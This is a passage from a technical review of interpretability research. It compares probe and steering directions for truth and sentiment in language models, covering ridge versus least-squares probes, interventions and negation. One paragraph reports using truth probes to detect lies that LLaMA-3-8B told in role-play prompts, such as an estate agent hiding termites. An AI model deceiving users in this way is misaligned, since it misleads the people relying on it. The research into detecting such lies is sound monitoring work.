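Researchers can't tell from the activations which of the two situations they are in. Suppose that in a different network, truth moves the activation along (1, 1) and an independent feature with variance 4 moves it along (0, 1). The class means differ by (1, 1), and the covariance matrix has 1 and 5 on the diagonal, exactly as in the confounded example. But in this network the mean difference is the truth direction, and the adjusted direction is 34° away from it. To tell the two networks apart, researchers need either labels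 for the second feature or an intervention.

### How later layers read the activation

So far, we have called a push good if it changes the truth feature and leaves the other feature alone. But researchers usually measure how far the push moves the model's answer. For a small push v, the answer changes by about r · v, where r lists how sensitive the answer is to each entry of the activation. The later layers determine r, which appears in neither formula, so we can't tell from the formulas which direction steers better.

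In the example with the independent feature, three possible versions of the later layers give three different results:

| What the later layers read | r | Effect of a unit push along the mean difference | Effect of a unit push along the adjusted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first entry only | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Truth, with familiarity cancelled out | (1, −0.75) | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| Truth plus familiarity | (1, 0.5) | 1.00 | 0.64 |

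In the second version, pushing along the adjusted direction has the larger effect on the answer. It also changes familiarity, but that doesn't matter because the later layers don't use familiarity. More generally, a push of a given length has the largest effect when it is along r. If training had made the later layers read truth as accurately as a linear readout can, r would be the covariance-adjusted direction, and the best probe direction would also be the most effective one to push along.

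There is a reasonable argument for the mean difference even then. Pushes that take the activation far outside its normal range are less reliable, and vᵀΣ⁻¹v measures how unusual a push v is relative to natural variation. Among all the pushes that raise the readout w · h by a given amount, the least unusual one points along Σw. For Fisher's weights, Σw is Δμ, so the mean difference is the least unusual way to produce a given change in the best probe's readout. But this argument again assumes that the network reads the activation as the best probe does.

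Sadeghi and Becker state the missing premise as an assumption that, to first order, behaviour responds only to the part of a push along Δμ. Their measurements mostly match this prediction, but for sentiment in two models, the rest of the push also had an effect.

The last step of a language model is simple enough to work out how reading and pushing are related. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start from the fact that a model turns the text so far into a vector λ and has another vector γ for each possible next word. The probability of a word is proportional to exp(λ · γ). For the concept male or female, the reading direction is the difference γ("queen") − γ("king"), since the component of λ along it sets the odds between the two words. If the French texts in a dataset were mostly about men, a probe fitted to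 detect gender could come to rely partly on whether the text is French, but this direction would not. The pushing direction has to change the odds between "king" and "queen" without changing unrelated choices, such as the one between English and French. It must therefore be at right angles to the reading directions of those other concepts, and in general it differs from the concept's own reading direction. Park and colleagues connect the two through a *causal inner product*, a way of measuring angles that puts concepts at right angles whenever they can vary independently. Their version of it gives

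pushing direction = Cov(γ)⁻¹ × reading direction,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors over the whole vocabulary. This rests on the assumption that, for a randomly chosen word, concepts that can vary independently are uncorrelated. The theory also leaves one scale factor per concept undetermined, and Park and colleagues set them all to one for lack of a principle. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) still builds on the causal inner product, but *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the right angles reported in this line of work turn up practically everywhere, including where they shouldn't.

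Park and colleagues also show that training doesn't determine the angles between these vectors. Multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix, and changing λ to compensate, changes the angles but leaves all the model's probabilities the same. The angles in the two examples above also depend on the choice of coordinates. Rescaling the activation so that it varies equally in every direction within a class makes the mean difference and the adjusted direction coincide. The angle between a probe and a steering direction is therefore hard to interpret without measuring what each direction does.

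### Directions along which the activation barely varies

Both examples assumed that the researcher knows the means and covariances exactly. In practice, researchers estimate them from limited data, and dividing by a small variance can then greatly magnify the estimation errors. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) show in *Pretty Linear Liars* that the resulting probe can predict well but have almost no effect when used for an intervention.

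They study regression probes, which predict a number, such as a person's year of birth, instead of a yes-or-no label. Ordinary least squares picks the weights that minimise the sum of squared prediction errors. Ridge regression also adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, to keep the weights small. (This λ is a number and has nothing to do with the vector λ of Park and colleagues.)

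The derivation is short if one chooses the right axes. The principal components of a set of activations are directions at right angles to one another along which the activations are uncorrelated. Let zⱼ be the coordinate of example j along one of these directions and fⱼ the number to predict, both with their means subtracted. Because the coordinates are uncorrelated, the total error splits into a separate problem for each direction. The weight w on this one minimises

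Σⱼ (wzⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw².

Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σⱼ zⱼ² + λ) = Σⱼ zⱼfⱼ. Dividing through by the number of examples, n, gives

w = cov / (variance + λ/n),

where cov is the covariance between the coordinate and the target, and the variance is that of the coordinate. Without a penalty, λ is 0 and the weight is cov / variance.

Now take a direction that has no real relation to the target. In a finite sample, its covariance with the target won't be exactly zero. Its typical size is σᵥσ_f/√n, where σᵥ and σ_f are the standard deviations of the coordinate and the target. Ordinary least squares divides this by σᵥ², so the typical weight is

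σ_f / (σᵥ√n).

The weight a direction gets from pure chance grows without limit as the variation along it, σᵥ, shrinks. With a penalty, the divisor can't fall below λ/n, and the weight shrinks towards zero as σᵥ does.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe is fit to 8,000 examples and the target has a standard deviation of 1. The network uses a direction with variance 4 that has a correlation of 0.5 with the target, so its covariance with the target is 1 and its weight is 0.25. A second direction, which the network doesn't use, has a standard deviation of 0.01. Chance alone typically gives this second direction a weight of about 1.1, which turns the probe 77° away from the direction the network uses. The readout hardly changes, because the unused coordinate varies by only about 0.01. But an interchange along the tilted direction would move the used coordinate only about 5% of the way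 from one input's value to the other's. A penalty of λ = 10,000 lowers the weight on the unused direction to about 0.0001, while the weight on the used direction falls only to 0.19.

The same fault can affect truth probes because, as Haufe and colleagues show, Fisher's discriminant is ordinary least squares with a two-valued target. The covariance between the activations and the label is then proportional to the difference between the class means, so increasing the penalty turns the probe from the covariance-adjusted direction towards that difference.

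### Birth years in Llama-2-7B

Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, which has 4,096 numbers in each activation. Each prompt was a person's name followed by "was born in 19", so the model's next digit gives the decade. They fitted probes to 8,000 of these prompts, using the activation at the end of the name in layer 8, which they chose because interventions worked best there.

They compared an ordinary least squares probe, a set of ridge probes with different penalties, and a direction found by DAS without regard to how well it predicts. They tested each direction with interchanges, replacing the component along it with the one from a second person's prompt. If the direction carries the birth year, the model's predicted decade should move to the second person's. The intervention loss is the mean squared difference, in decades, between the model's average prediction after the interchange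 and the second person's true decade.

| Direction | Prediction error | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The birth years have a variance of 1 after rescaling, so the ordinary probe accounts for 93% of their variation in the data used to fit it. Yet intervening along its direction gives the same loss as not intervening. The ridge probe predicts less well, but intervening along its direction roughly halves the loss, nearly matching DAS. Unrelated directions in a space this large are almost at right angles, so an angle of 26.3° is much smaller than expected by chance.

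Most of the ordinary probe's weight was on the kind of direction the theory describes. Of the 4,096 principal components, 3,976 had covariances with birth year within three standard errors of zero. Interchanges along the components with the most probe weight hardly changed the output. Components that are ineffective individually could still have an effect in combination, so Emneby and colleagues used DAS to search combinations of the 100 with the largest weights, and found no effective direction. But those 100 held only 35% of the probe's squared weight, so the search didn't cover most of the probe.

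A standard held-out test would have caught the problem in this experiment. When Emneby and colleagues fitted the probes to 80% of the prompts and tested them on the rest, the ordinary probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28.

### A case that held-out accuracy misses

Their second experiment used a small transformer that Shai and colleagues had trained in 2024 to predict the output of a simple random process. The process moves between three hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. Predicting the next symbol as well as possible requires tracking how probable each hidden state is, given the symbols so far. These three probabilities are the *belief state*. Shai and colleagues had shown that a linear probe can read them from the network almost perfectly, but they hadn't tested whether the network uses the directions the probe finds.

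This network allows a stricter test because the rules of the process determine the correct output for any belief state. Emneby and colleagues fitted the probes to every possible sequence of one to eight symbols, weighted by probability, so there was no sampling error. They then made the smallest change to the activation that would set the probe's readout to a chosen belief state, and compared the network's predictions with the correct ones for that state.

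| Direction | Prediction error | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |

The ordinary probe's intervention loss was over 100 times the ridge probe's. The ordinary probe put such large weights on directions along which the activations vary little that a tiny change to the activation could produce any readout, and the network's predictions hardly changed.

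On sequences kept out of the fit, the ordinary probe's error was 0.0004 and the ridge probe's was 0.0049, so a researcher who went by held-out accuracy would have picked the ordinary probe, even though pushing along its direction didn't work. A held-out test penalises a probe for relying on a covariance that disappears in new data. In this network, the small covariance between the quiet directions and the belief state persists in new data, so the test doesn't penalise the ordinary probe for relying on it, even though the network doesn't use it.

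It's less clear how often this happens in larger models. A single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, or a standard deviation of about a billionth, held 91.5% of the ordinary probe's squared weight. Variation that small may be little more than rounding error, though Emneby and colleagues do not determine its origin. Discarding such directions before fitting a probe might remove much of the fault without any penalty.

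### Choosing the penalty by intervention

Researchers usually choose the ridge penalty by held-out accuracy. Emneby and colleagues recommend fitting probes with a range of penalties and keeping the probe with the lowest intervention loss. As the penalty increased in both experiments, prediction error on the fitted data rose steadily, while intervention loss fell and then rose.

Sampling error could again be the reason too large a penalty hurts. As λ grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances, and sampling error can give a direction a covariance with the target even when the two are unrelated. In the Llama-2-7B activations, the largest principal component has a variance of 25,570. With 8,000 examples, chance alone would typically give it a covariance of about 1.8 with the birth year, more than the used direction had in the invented example above. Under a moderate penalty, the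 component's weight stays tiny because the covariance is still divided by this large variance. A very large penalty swamps the variances, so the chance covariance counts in full. The mean difference would have the same weakness, since it doesn't divide by the variance.

This also helps reconcile the paper with Haufe and colleagues, who warn that regularisation doesn't make a probe's weights interpretable. A penalty on the weights imposes no particular structure on the pattern, and a ridge probe with a moderate penalty is still a mixture of filter and pattern. Emneby and colleagues use the intervention, not the penalty, to show that the resulting direction has an effect.

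Two problems make the recommendation hard to assess. Emneby and colleagues don't report how well a ridge probe would steer if they chose its penalty by held-out accuracy, the comparison most relevant to someone who already uses ridge regression. They also used the same data to choose the penalty and to measure the intervention loss. The bias is probably small, since they chose among only about a dozen probes and, as they point out, fitted each without any information about interventions. But they selected the direction for its effect, as Arditi and colleagues did with refusal directions, so its success doesn't show that good probes find the directions a network uses.

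Emneby and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They tested only one language model. Even the best directions gave only partial control, with an intervention loss of 6.4, which corresponds to a typical error of two and a half decades. Their theory covers regression on continuous targets, while most probes use logistic regression on yes-or-no labels. It shows that ordinary least squares tends to put weight on low-variance directions unrelated to the target, but it doesn't show that a ridge probe will find the direction the network uses, or that this direction must have high variance.

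## What did the experiments on truth directions find?

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier to separate true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. It did well on plain statements, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that it failed on statements with "not" inserted. According to *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024), Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifier had learned a feature that correlates with truth in its training data but not beyond it.

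That classifier was a small neural network, but linear probes had the same problem. Burns and colleagues had fitted linear probes without truth labels, using *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation have probabilities that add up to one. According to *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024), Levinstein and Herrmann tested both kinds of probe and found that they failed on negated statements even when the training data included some.

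Levinstein and Herrmann also doubted that such methods could isolate truth. A probe might instead read whether people commonly believe a statement, for example, and its training data may not include any statements for which truth and common belief differ.

### Pushing towards truthful answers

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tested truth directions in LLaMA-7B by pushing the model's activations along them. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt people into misconceptions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. They fitted a separate probe to the output of each attention head, a component that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The best probe classified 83.3% of held-out answers correctly. While the model wrote its own answers, they pushed the outputs of the heads with the most accurate probes in the truthful direction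 at every token.

The table below compares several directions. The score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by always replying "I have no comment". The last column is the KL divergence, which measures how much pushing along each direction changed the model's predictions on ordinary web text.

| Direction | True and informative | Change in predictions on web text |
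|---|---|---|
| No push | 30.5% | 0 |
| Random | 31.2% | 0.02 |
| CCS | 33.4% | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 34.8% | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 42.3% | 0.27 |

Pushing along the mean difference raised the score by 11.8 points, while pushing along the probe weights raised it by 4.3. Li and colleagues suggest that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes truthful text. They tuned the strength of the push separately for each direction, which gave the probe weights a reasonable chance. But the mean difference also disturbed the model's other predictions over four times as much, as measured by KL divergence. For small pushes, this divergence grows roughly with the square of the push. Weakening the push along the mean difference until both directions disturbed the predictions equally would therefore leave a gain of between 5 and 6 points, not far above 4.3.

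In TruthfulQA, truth may also correlate with denial. Many of the true answers deny something, such as that blood type affects personality or that anything in particular happens if you smash a mirror. A direction that only made the model more inclined to deny things would also raise the score. The same push gave small gains on three other benchmarks, for example from 46.6% to 51.3% on questions that people had typed into Google. This is some evidence against that explanation, because those questions weren't designed around misconceptions.

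### Statements paired with their negations

Marks and Tegmark addressed Levinstein and Herrmann's challenge with sets of simple statements that the models could very likely label correctly as true or false. For each city, they wrote one true statement and one false one about which country it is in. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country was the right answer, so a statement that ends in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other. They also used 354 statements about the meanings of Spanish words and number comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four".

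Most importantly, they paired these sets with opposites. They negated the statements about cities and translations with "not" and wrote a second set of number comparisons with "smaller" in place of "larger". A feature that correlates positively with truth in one set and negatively in its opposite then largely cancels out. The probability of the text is one such feature. Its correlation with truth is 0.95 for the plain translation statements and −0.89 for the negated ones, even stronger than for the cities.

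Adding the negated cities to the training data improved the probes' accuracy on other sets, mostly on negated translations. In LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, probes trained on both kinds of number comparison classified over 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. Number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary have little in common on the surface, so these probes can't have relied on a feature specific to numbers.

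They also fitted probes to text unrelated to facts. They had LLaMA-13B write 10,000 passages and ended each one with either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable. A probe that separates these endings detects probable text. It classified the plain translations accurately, as expected from the correlation of 0.95, but did worse than chance on some sets where probability and truth are negatively correlated. The truth probes did well on such sets, so they must have detected something besides probability.

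### The normalized indirect effect

Marks and Tegmark then tested whether shifting the model's activations along these directions changes its output about a statement. They gave it two translations already marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by a new translation and the words "This statement is:". They added the direction to the activations at the last word of the new translation and the full stop after it, in the group of layers identified by their earlier copying experiment.

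Let *D* be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, averaged over a set of statements. For false statements, the *normalized indirect effect* is

effect = (*D* for false statements after the push − *D* for false statements) / (*D* for true statements − *D* for false statements).

Suppose *D* is 0.5 for true statements and −0.3 for false ones, and the push raises the latter to 0.38. The effect is then 0.68/0.8, or 0.85. An effect of 0 means the push didn't change *D*, and an effect of 1 means the model calls false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. For true statements, Marks and Tegmark subtract the direction and swap the roles of true and false in the formula. *D* is an average of probabilities, so an effect of 0.85 doesn't mean that 85% of the answers flipped.

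| Training data | Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
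| "Larger" comparisons | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| "Larger" comparisons | Mean difference | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | Mean difference | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Probable text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Probable text | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

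In LLaMA-2-13B, the mean-difference probe had a much larger effect than the logistic regression probe. This could not have been predicted from their accuracy, since both classified the translations about equally well.

In LLaMA-2-70B, most of the gap disappeared. Averaged over the two columns, the mean difference fitted to truth data had a larger effect by about 0.3 to 0.7 in the smaller model. In the larger model, its advantage was at most 0.08, and for the cities alone its effect was slightly smaller. This is partly because every direction fitted to truth data had an effect of at least 0.89 on true statements in the larger model, which left little room for differences. False statements left more room, and the mean difference had a larger effect on them for all four truth datasets, by 0.03 to 0.20.

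Accuracy also didn't predict the effect across training sets. Adding the "smaller" comparisons to the "larger" ones made the probes more accurate on translations. But in LLaMA-2-13B, the same change reduced the effect of the mean difference from 0.71 to 0.26 on false statements and from 0.79 to 0.53 on true ones. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising and don't explain it.

### Does the direction matter, or the length of the push?

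The two directions in this comparison differ in length as well as angle. Marks and Tegmark scaled each push so that, according to its own probe, it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. If w is the probe's direction, with length one, and Δμ is the mean difference, the push *c*w has to satisfy

w · *c*w = w · Δμ,

so *c* = |Δμ| cos φ, where φ is the angle between w and Δμ. The push along the mean difference has length |Δμ|, and the push along the logistic direction is shorter by a factor of cos φ. The part of the logistic push that lies along Δμ is shorter again, at |Δμ| cos²φ. At 60°, for example, the logistic push has half the length of the other one, and its component along the mean difference is only a quarter as long.

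Suppose a push affects behaviour only through its component along Δμ, and in proportion to that component. For the probes fitted to cities and negations, an angle of about 52° between the logistic regression direction and Δμ would then explain the gap between 0.33 and 0.85, and an angle of about 43° would explain the gap between 0.52 and 0.97. Such angles are unremarkable in a space with thousands of dimensions. Logistic regression could therefore have found a direction that is fairly effective per unit of push, and still have scored poorly because the push was too short.

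The shifts were also larger than the scaling suggests. *MURANO*, a 2026 reproduction, adds the vector at seven successive layers. The additions accumulate, so by the last of these layers the activation has moved by roughly seven times the vector, unless the layers in between counteract the change. An effect near 1 therefore doesn't show that a shift equal to the natural difference between false and true is enough to change the answer.

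Schouten and colleagues come closer to separating direction from length. They also pushed activations in LLaMA-2-13B, but gave every push the length of the mean difference. Logistic regression still had a smaller effect. However, they measured a different outcome by moving the activation of a premise, such as the claim that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and checking how a probe's readout changed for a later statement that the premise supports or contradicts. They used each method's own probe for this readout, so the methods differed in how the effect was measured as well as in the direction of the push. The effects were modest, with the largest change around ten percentage points.

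*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) also found that the mean difference affected the output more than other probe directions did. Its intervention reflects the activation about its average along the probe's direction, so a component above the average ends up equally far below it. This moves the activation further along directions in which it varies more. Logistic probes tend to favour directions with little variation, so reflecting along those directions may again move the activation less.

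The advantage of the mean difference has thus appeared in several kinds of intervention, but none of these experiments changes only the direction. Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) used *MURANO*, a software library for interpretability experiments, to repeat one of the interventions on LLaMA-2-13B. For the mean difference fitted to cities and negations, they obtained effects of 0.88 and 0.98, close to the original 0.85 and 0.97. They didn't repeat the intervention with logistic regression, so their results confirm the strong effect of the mean difference but not the weak effect of logistic regression.

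### A direction fitted to probable text

The last two rows of the table are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that these interventions identify truth. The mean difference between probable and improbable endings had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in LLaMA-2-13B, although the training passages had no truth labels and a probe using this direction does worse than chance on some true and false statements. The direction had a larger effect than those found by logistic regression on cities and their negations and by the mean difference on both kinds of number comparison.

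Marks and Tegmark describe this direction as a surprisingly good baseline, but weaker than the truth directions. This holds for true statements in LLaMA-2-70B, where the baseline's effect was 0.27 and every truth direction's was at least 0.89. But for false statements in the same model, the baseline's effect was 0.68, larger than that of three of the four mean differences fitted to truth data.

They suggest that the correlation of 0.95 between truth and probability in the plain translations may explain the result. A model could do well at judging these translations by checking whether the English word was probable, and pushing along a probability direction would then change its answer. The probe may also have learned something broader than probability from the passages. An ending to which the model assigns low probability is often wrong in some way, perhaps ungrammatical or nonsensical, and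 a model could have one variable that covers all these kinds of error. The table also doesn't include random directions of the same length, so it's hard to tell how much of the effect any push of that size would produce.

An intervention on negated translations would help decide between these explanations. Adding a truth direction should still push the answer towards TRUE. But if the model judges negated statements correctly, a high probability should make it less likely to answer TRUE or have no effect, because the improbable negated translations are mostly true. Marks and Tegmark measured the effect only on plain translations.

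Until someone runs such a test, a strong effect on whether the model answers TRUE or FALSE isn't enough to show that a direction represents truth. The probable-text direction shows that the three properties from the start don't always occur together. It predicts truth in some datasets and changes the model's answers, but it clearly responds to something other than truth. Truth directions may themselves mix several features, which would be a further problem.

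### Why negation reverses some probes

Bürger and colleagues offer a simple account of the failure on negated statements. They model the activation over the end of a statement as

h ≈ (mean for the topic and sentence type) + τ g + τ*p* q,

where τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *p* is +1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector g is a general truth direction. The vector q points from false to true in plain statements and from true to false in negated ones.

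In plain statements, the difference between the class means is 2(g + q), so a probe fitted only to these statements mixes the two directions. In negated statements, the difference is 2(g − q). With equal numbers of both, q cancels and leaves 2g. This is the same problem as the confounded feature in the earlier worked example, and balancing the data again fixes it.

The formula also shows when a probe fitted to plain statements will fail. The gap between true and false negated statements along g + q is proportional to

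(g + q) · (g − q) = |g|² − |q|².

If q is longer than g, the gap is negative and the probe labels true negated statements as false. If q and g have the same length, the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones. It labels them correctly only when g is longer.

Bürger and colleagues fitted both vectors at layer 12 of LLaMA-3-8B. Readouts along g separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.98 across plain and negated statements. Readouts along q had an AUROC near 1 for plain statements and near 0 for negated ones. The direction g also separated true from false in "and" and "or" sentences and in German translations that were not in the training data.

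However, the balance between g and q depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the decomposition at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, q accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and g for only about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and in the middle layers g accounted for more than q. A probe fitted to plain city statements behaved as the formula predicts. In layers 4 to 10, its AUROC was nearly perfect on the plain statements but close to 0 on the negated ones, so it ranked true negated statements below false ones almost every time. In later layers it ranked both kinds correctly.

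Marks and Tegmark had seen the same progression in LLaMA-2-13B. The direction separating true from false city statements and the direction doing the same for negated city statements were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned. They suggested that early layers represent something like close association, and later layers a more abstract concept such as truth. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional picture as a transitional stage in the model's processing. The failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found may come from probing a layer where truth isn't yet the dominant feature, so it doesn't show that the model never represents truth.

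Bürger and colleagues ran no interventions, so their results don't show whether the model uses g. The nearest evidence comes from comparing two rows of Marks and Tegmark's table. Adding negations to the city data, which removes q from the mean difference, raised the mean difference's effect on false statements from 0.77 to 0.85 in LLaMA-2-13B and from 0.58 to 0.81 in LLaMA-2-70B. One would expect this increase if the model uses g more than q, but the test statements were all plain, and pushing along q might also favour TRUE on plain statements.

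Bürger and colleagues compared how well the probes detect lies. They gave LLaMA-3-8B role-playing prompts, such as one in which an estate agent has a reason to hide termites, and sorted its replies by hand. They fitted all the probes only to simple statements, both plain and negated. Logistic regression scored 94.6% on simple statements about new topics, but only 79% on 104 clear lies and honest replies. The mean difference scored 92.2% and 90.5%. Their own method, which combines the readout along g with a readout of whether the sentence is negated, scored about 94% on both. The best predictor on simple statements was therefore far from the best on the role-playing replies, even without any intervention on the activations. However, the replies came from only 52 prompts, and the result for logistic regression varied by about 8 points between training samples.

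### Other things that move the readout

A truth probe's output should stay the same when irrelevant text comes before the statement. Schouten and colleagues tested this with school science questions. They placed a relevant premise before each proposed answer, then replaced the premise with an unrelated one or with random characters. They divided the change in output caused by the irrelevant text by the change caused by the relevant premise, so an ideal probe would score 0.

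For LLaMA-2-7B, a logistic probe fitted to examples without premises scored 1.04 with random characters and 0.90 with unrelated premises. The mean-difference probe scored 0.68 and 0.79, respectively. Fitting the probes to examples with premises reduced all four scores to between 0.5 and 0.6, so irrelevant text still moved the readout at least half as much as relevant text did.

Some of this may come from the model rather than the probes. When Schouten and colleagues replaced the probe with the model's own choice between the words "correct" and "incorrect", that choice scored 0.96 and 0.90. If irrelevant text affects the variable behind the model's answers, a probe that reads that variable accurately will also react to the text. It would then be a poor probe for truth, even though it reads the variable the model uses.

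Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions also depend on the kind of statement. They added tasks in which the model has to count, such as checking whether exactly two cities on a list of five are in Germany. A probe fitted to these statements reached an AUROC of 0.82 on held-out ones, so a linear probe can distinguish true from false ones to some extent. But a probe fitted to a simpler version with two cities reached only 0.57 on the longer lists. Similarly, probes fitted to sums with one operation did much worse on sums with two or three. The harder statements are also longer, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

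The wording of the prompt also matters. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the directions fitted to simple facts became almost perpendicular to those fitted to the bare statements. A large angle between two probes' weights is only weak evidence that the probes read different things, as the brain-recording example showed, so Poulis and colleagues also tested each bare-statement probe on the activations from the new prompt. In some layers its AUROC fell sharply. But adding the question made probes fitted to arithmetic transfer better to facts about cities.

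This makes Marks and Tegmark's interventions harder to interpret, because they fitted their directions to bare statements but shifted activations along them in a prompt with two worked examples. The strong effects in LLaMA-2-13B show that such a direction can still work after the prompt changes, but not that a probe fitted in the new prompt would have found the same direction. Poulis and colleagues' results don't settle this, because they studied only the readouts and not the models' answers.

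### Truth and common belief

None of these experiments resolves Levinstein and Herrmann's other objection. Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose uncontroversial statements, so, as they acknowledge, they can't distinguish truth from features such as "commonly believed" or "verifiable". If every true statement in the data is commonly believed and no false one is, neither formula for a direction can separate common belief from truth. Negating the statements doesn't help, because people who believe Paris is in France also believe it is not in Egypt.

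TruthfulQA contains questions on which common belief is wrong, so the gains that Li and colleagues report are some evidence for a direction closer to truth than to common belief. But the true answers may share a debunking style. A cleaner test would use true statements that most people reject and false ones that most people accept, all worded in the same style.

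## Do reading and steering favour different directions in other concepts and newer models?

In the truth experiments, pushing along the mean difference usually changed a model's answers more than pushing along a logistic probe's weights. But the pushes differed in strength, and most of the models date from 2023. Sadeghi and Becker controlled for strength and compared directions for truth and sentiment in three newer models. They found that the best direction for reading a concept differs from the best direction for steering it.

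### Comparing directions at equal disturbance

Sadeghi and Becker tested a series of directions that runs from the covariance-adjusted direction to the mean difference:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a penalty that, as in ridge regression, turns w towards the mean difference as it grows. They express penalties as multiples of τ, the average within-class variance of the activation's entries, because activations in some models are far larger than in others. They tried 13 penalties from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, and the mean difference itself, in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B.

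To score reading, they computed the AUROC on held-out TruthfulQA answers and Yelp reviews. To score steering towards truth, they measured how much it raised the log probability of the true answer relative to the most probable false one. To score sentiment steering, they gave the model the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was" and measured the change in the odds of words like "great" against words like "terrible".

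A push of a given length may hardly affect the model along one direction and garble its output along another, so Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at equal disturbance rather than equal length. They measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the push on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia, and took each direction's effect at the strength that produced a small, fixed divergence. This let them push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard along the direction at λ = τ as along the mean difference.

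The control only covers neutral text, so a push that hardly changes predictions on Wikipedia could still disrupt answers to questions. The level of disturbance mattered little, though, as the best steering direction was always at 3τ or beyond across a sixteen-fold range.

### The best probe and the best push

In all six combinations of model and concept, reading worked best at penalties between τ and 3τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. The AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best between 10τ and 316τ, much closer to the mean difference.

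How well the best probe steered compared with the mean difference depended on the concept. For truth, the direction at τ had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference (0.99 to 1.11 times its effect), and a direction between the two steered better than either.

Sadeghi and Becker had set a test for such intermediate directions in advance. A direction chosen on one half of the held-out data had to beat the mean difference by at least 10% on the other half. For sentiment, the gain was 27% to 56%. For truth, the directions failed the test in all three models, though only narrowly in Qwen.

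They also repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, with a coarser set of six directions. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for reading was. The exception was truth at an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference didn't steer towards truth at all. The 60 combinations come from only three models and two concepts, and nearby layers of a model are similar, so they provide far fewer than 60 independent confirmations.

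Sadeghi and Becker assume that only the part of a push along the mean difference has an effect, which explains most of the weak steering at τ. The relative effect should then equal the cosine similarity between the two directions (0.25 to 0.46) times the relative strength of the push. For truth in Llama, the predicted effect was 38% and the measured effect was 21%. In Qwen, they were 33% and 25%. In Gemma, the measured effect was 64%, nearly twice the predicted 33%, so other parts of the push must matter there.

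### Reading and pushing on the same text

In these experiments, the texts used to fit the directions differed from the steering prompts. For sentiment, the directions came from the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts had only 24 words of the review plus the closing phrase. Sadeghi and Becker therefore ran a control with matching texts.

| Concept | Model | Effect at τ relative to the mean difference, original texts | Same, matched texts | Best reading, matched texts | Best steering, matched texts |
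|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | τ to 3τ | 100τ to 316τ |
| Truth | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | τ to 3τ | 100τ |
| Truth | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 0.3τ to τ | 3τ to 10τ |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 32τ | 100τ to 316τ |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 3τ to 10τ | 32τ to 316τ |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 3τ | 10τ to the mean difference |

Steering still favoured directions closer to the mean difference in every case, but the strengths changed considerably. For sentiment, the direction at τ now steered much less well than the mean difference. The advantage of intermediate directions also disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen. Sentiment probes therefore performed well in the main experiment largely because of the mismatch between the texts.

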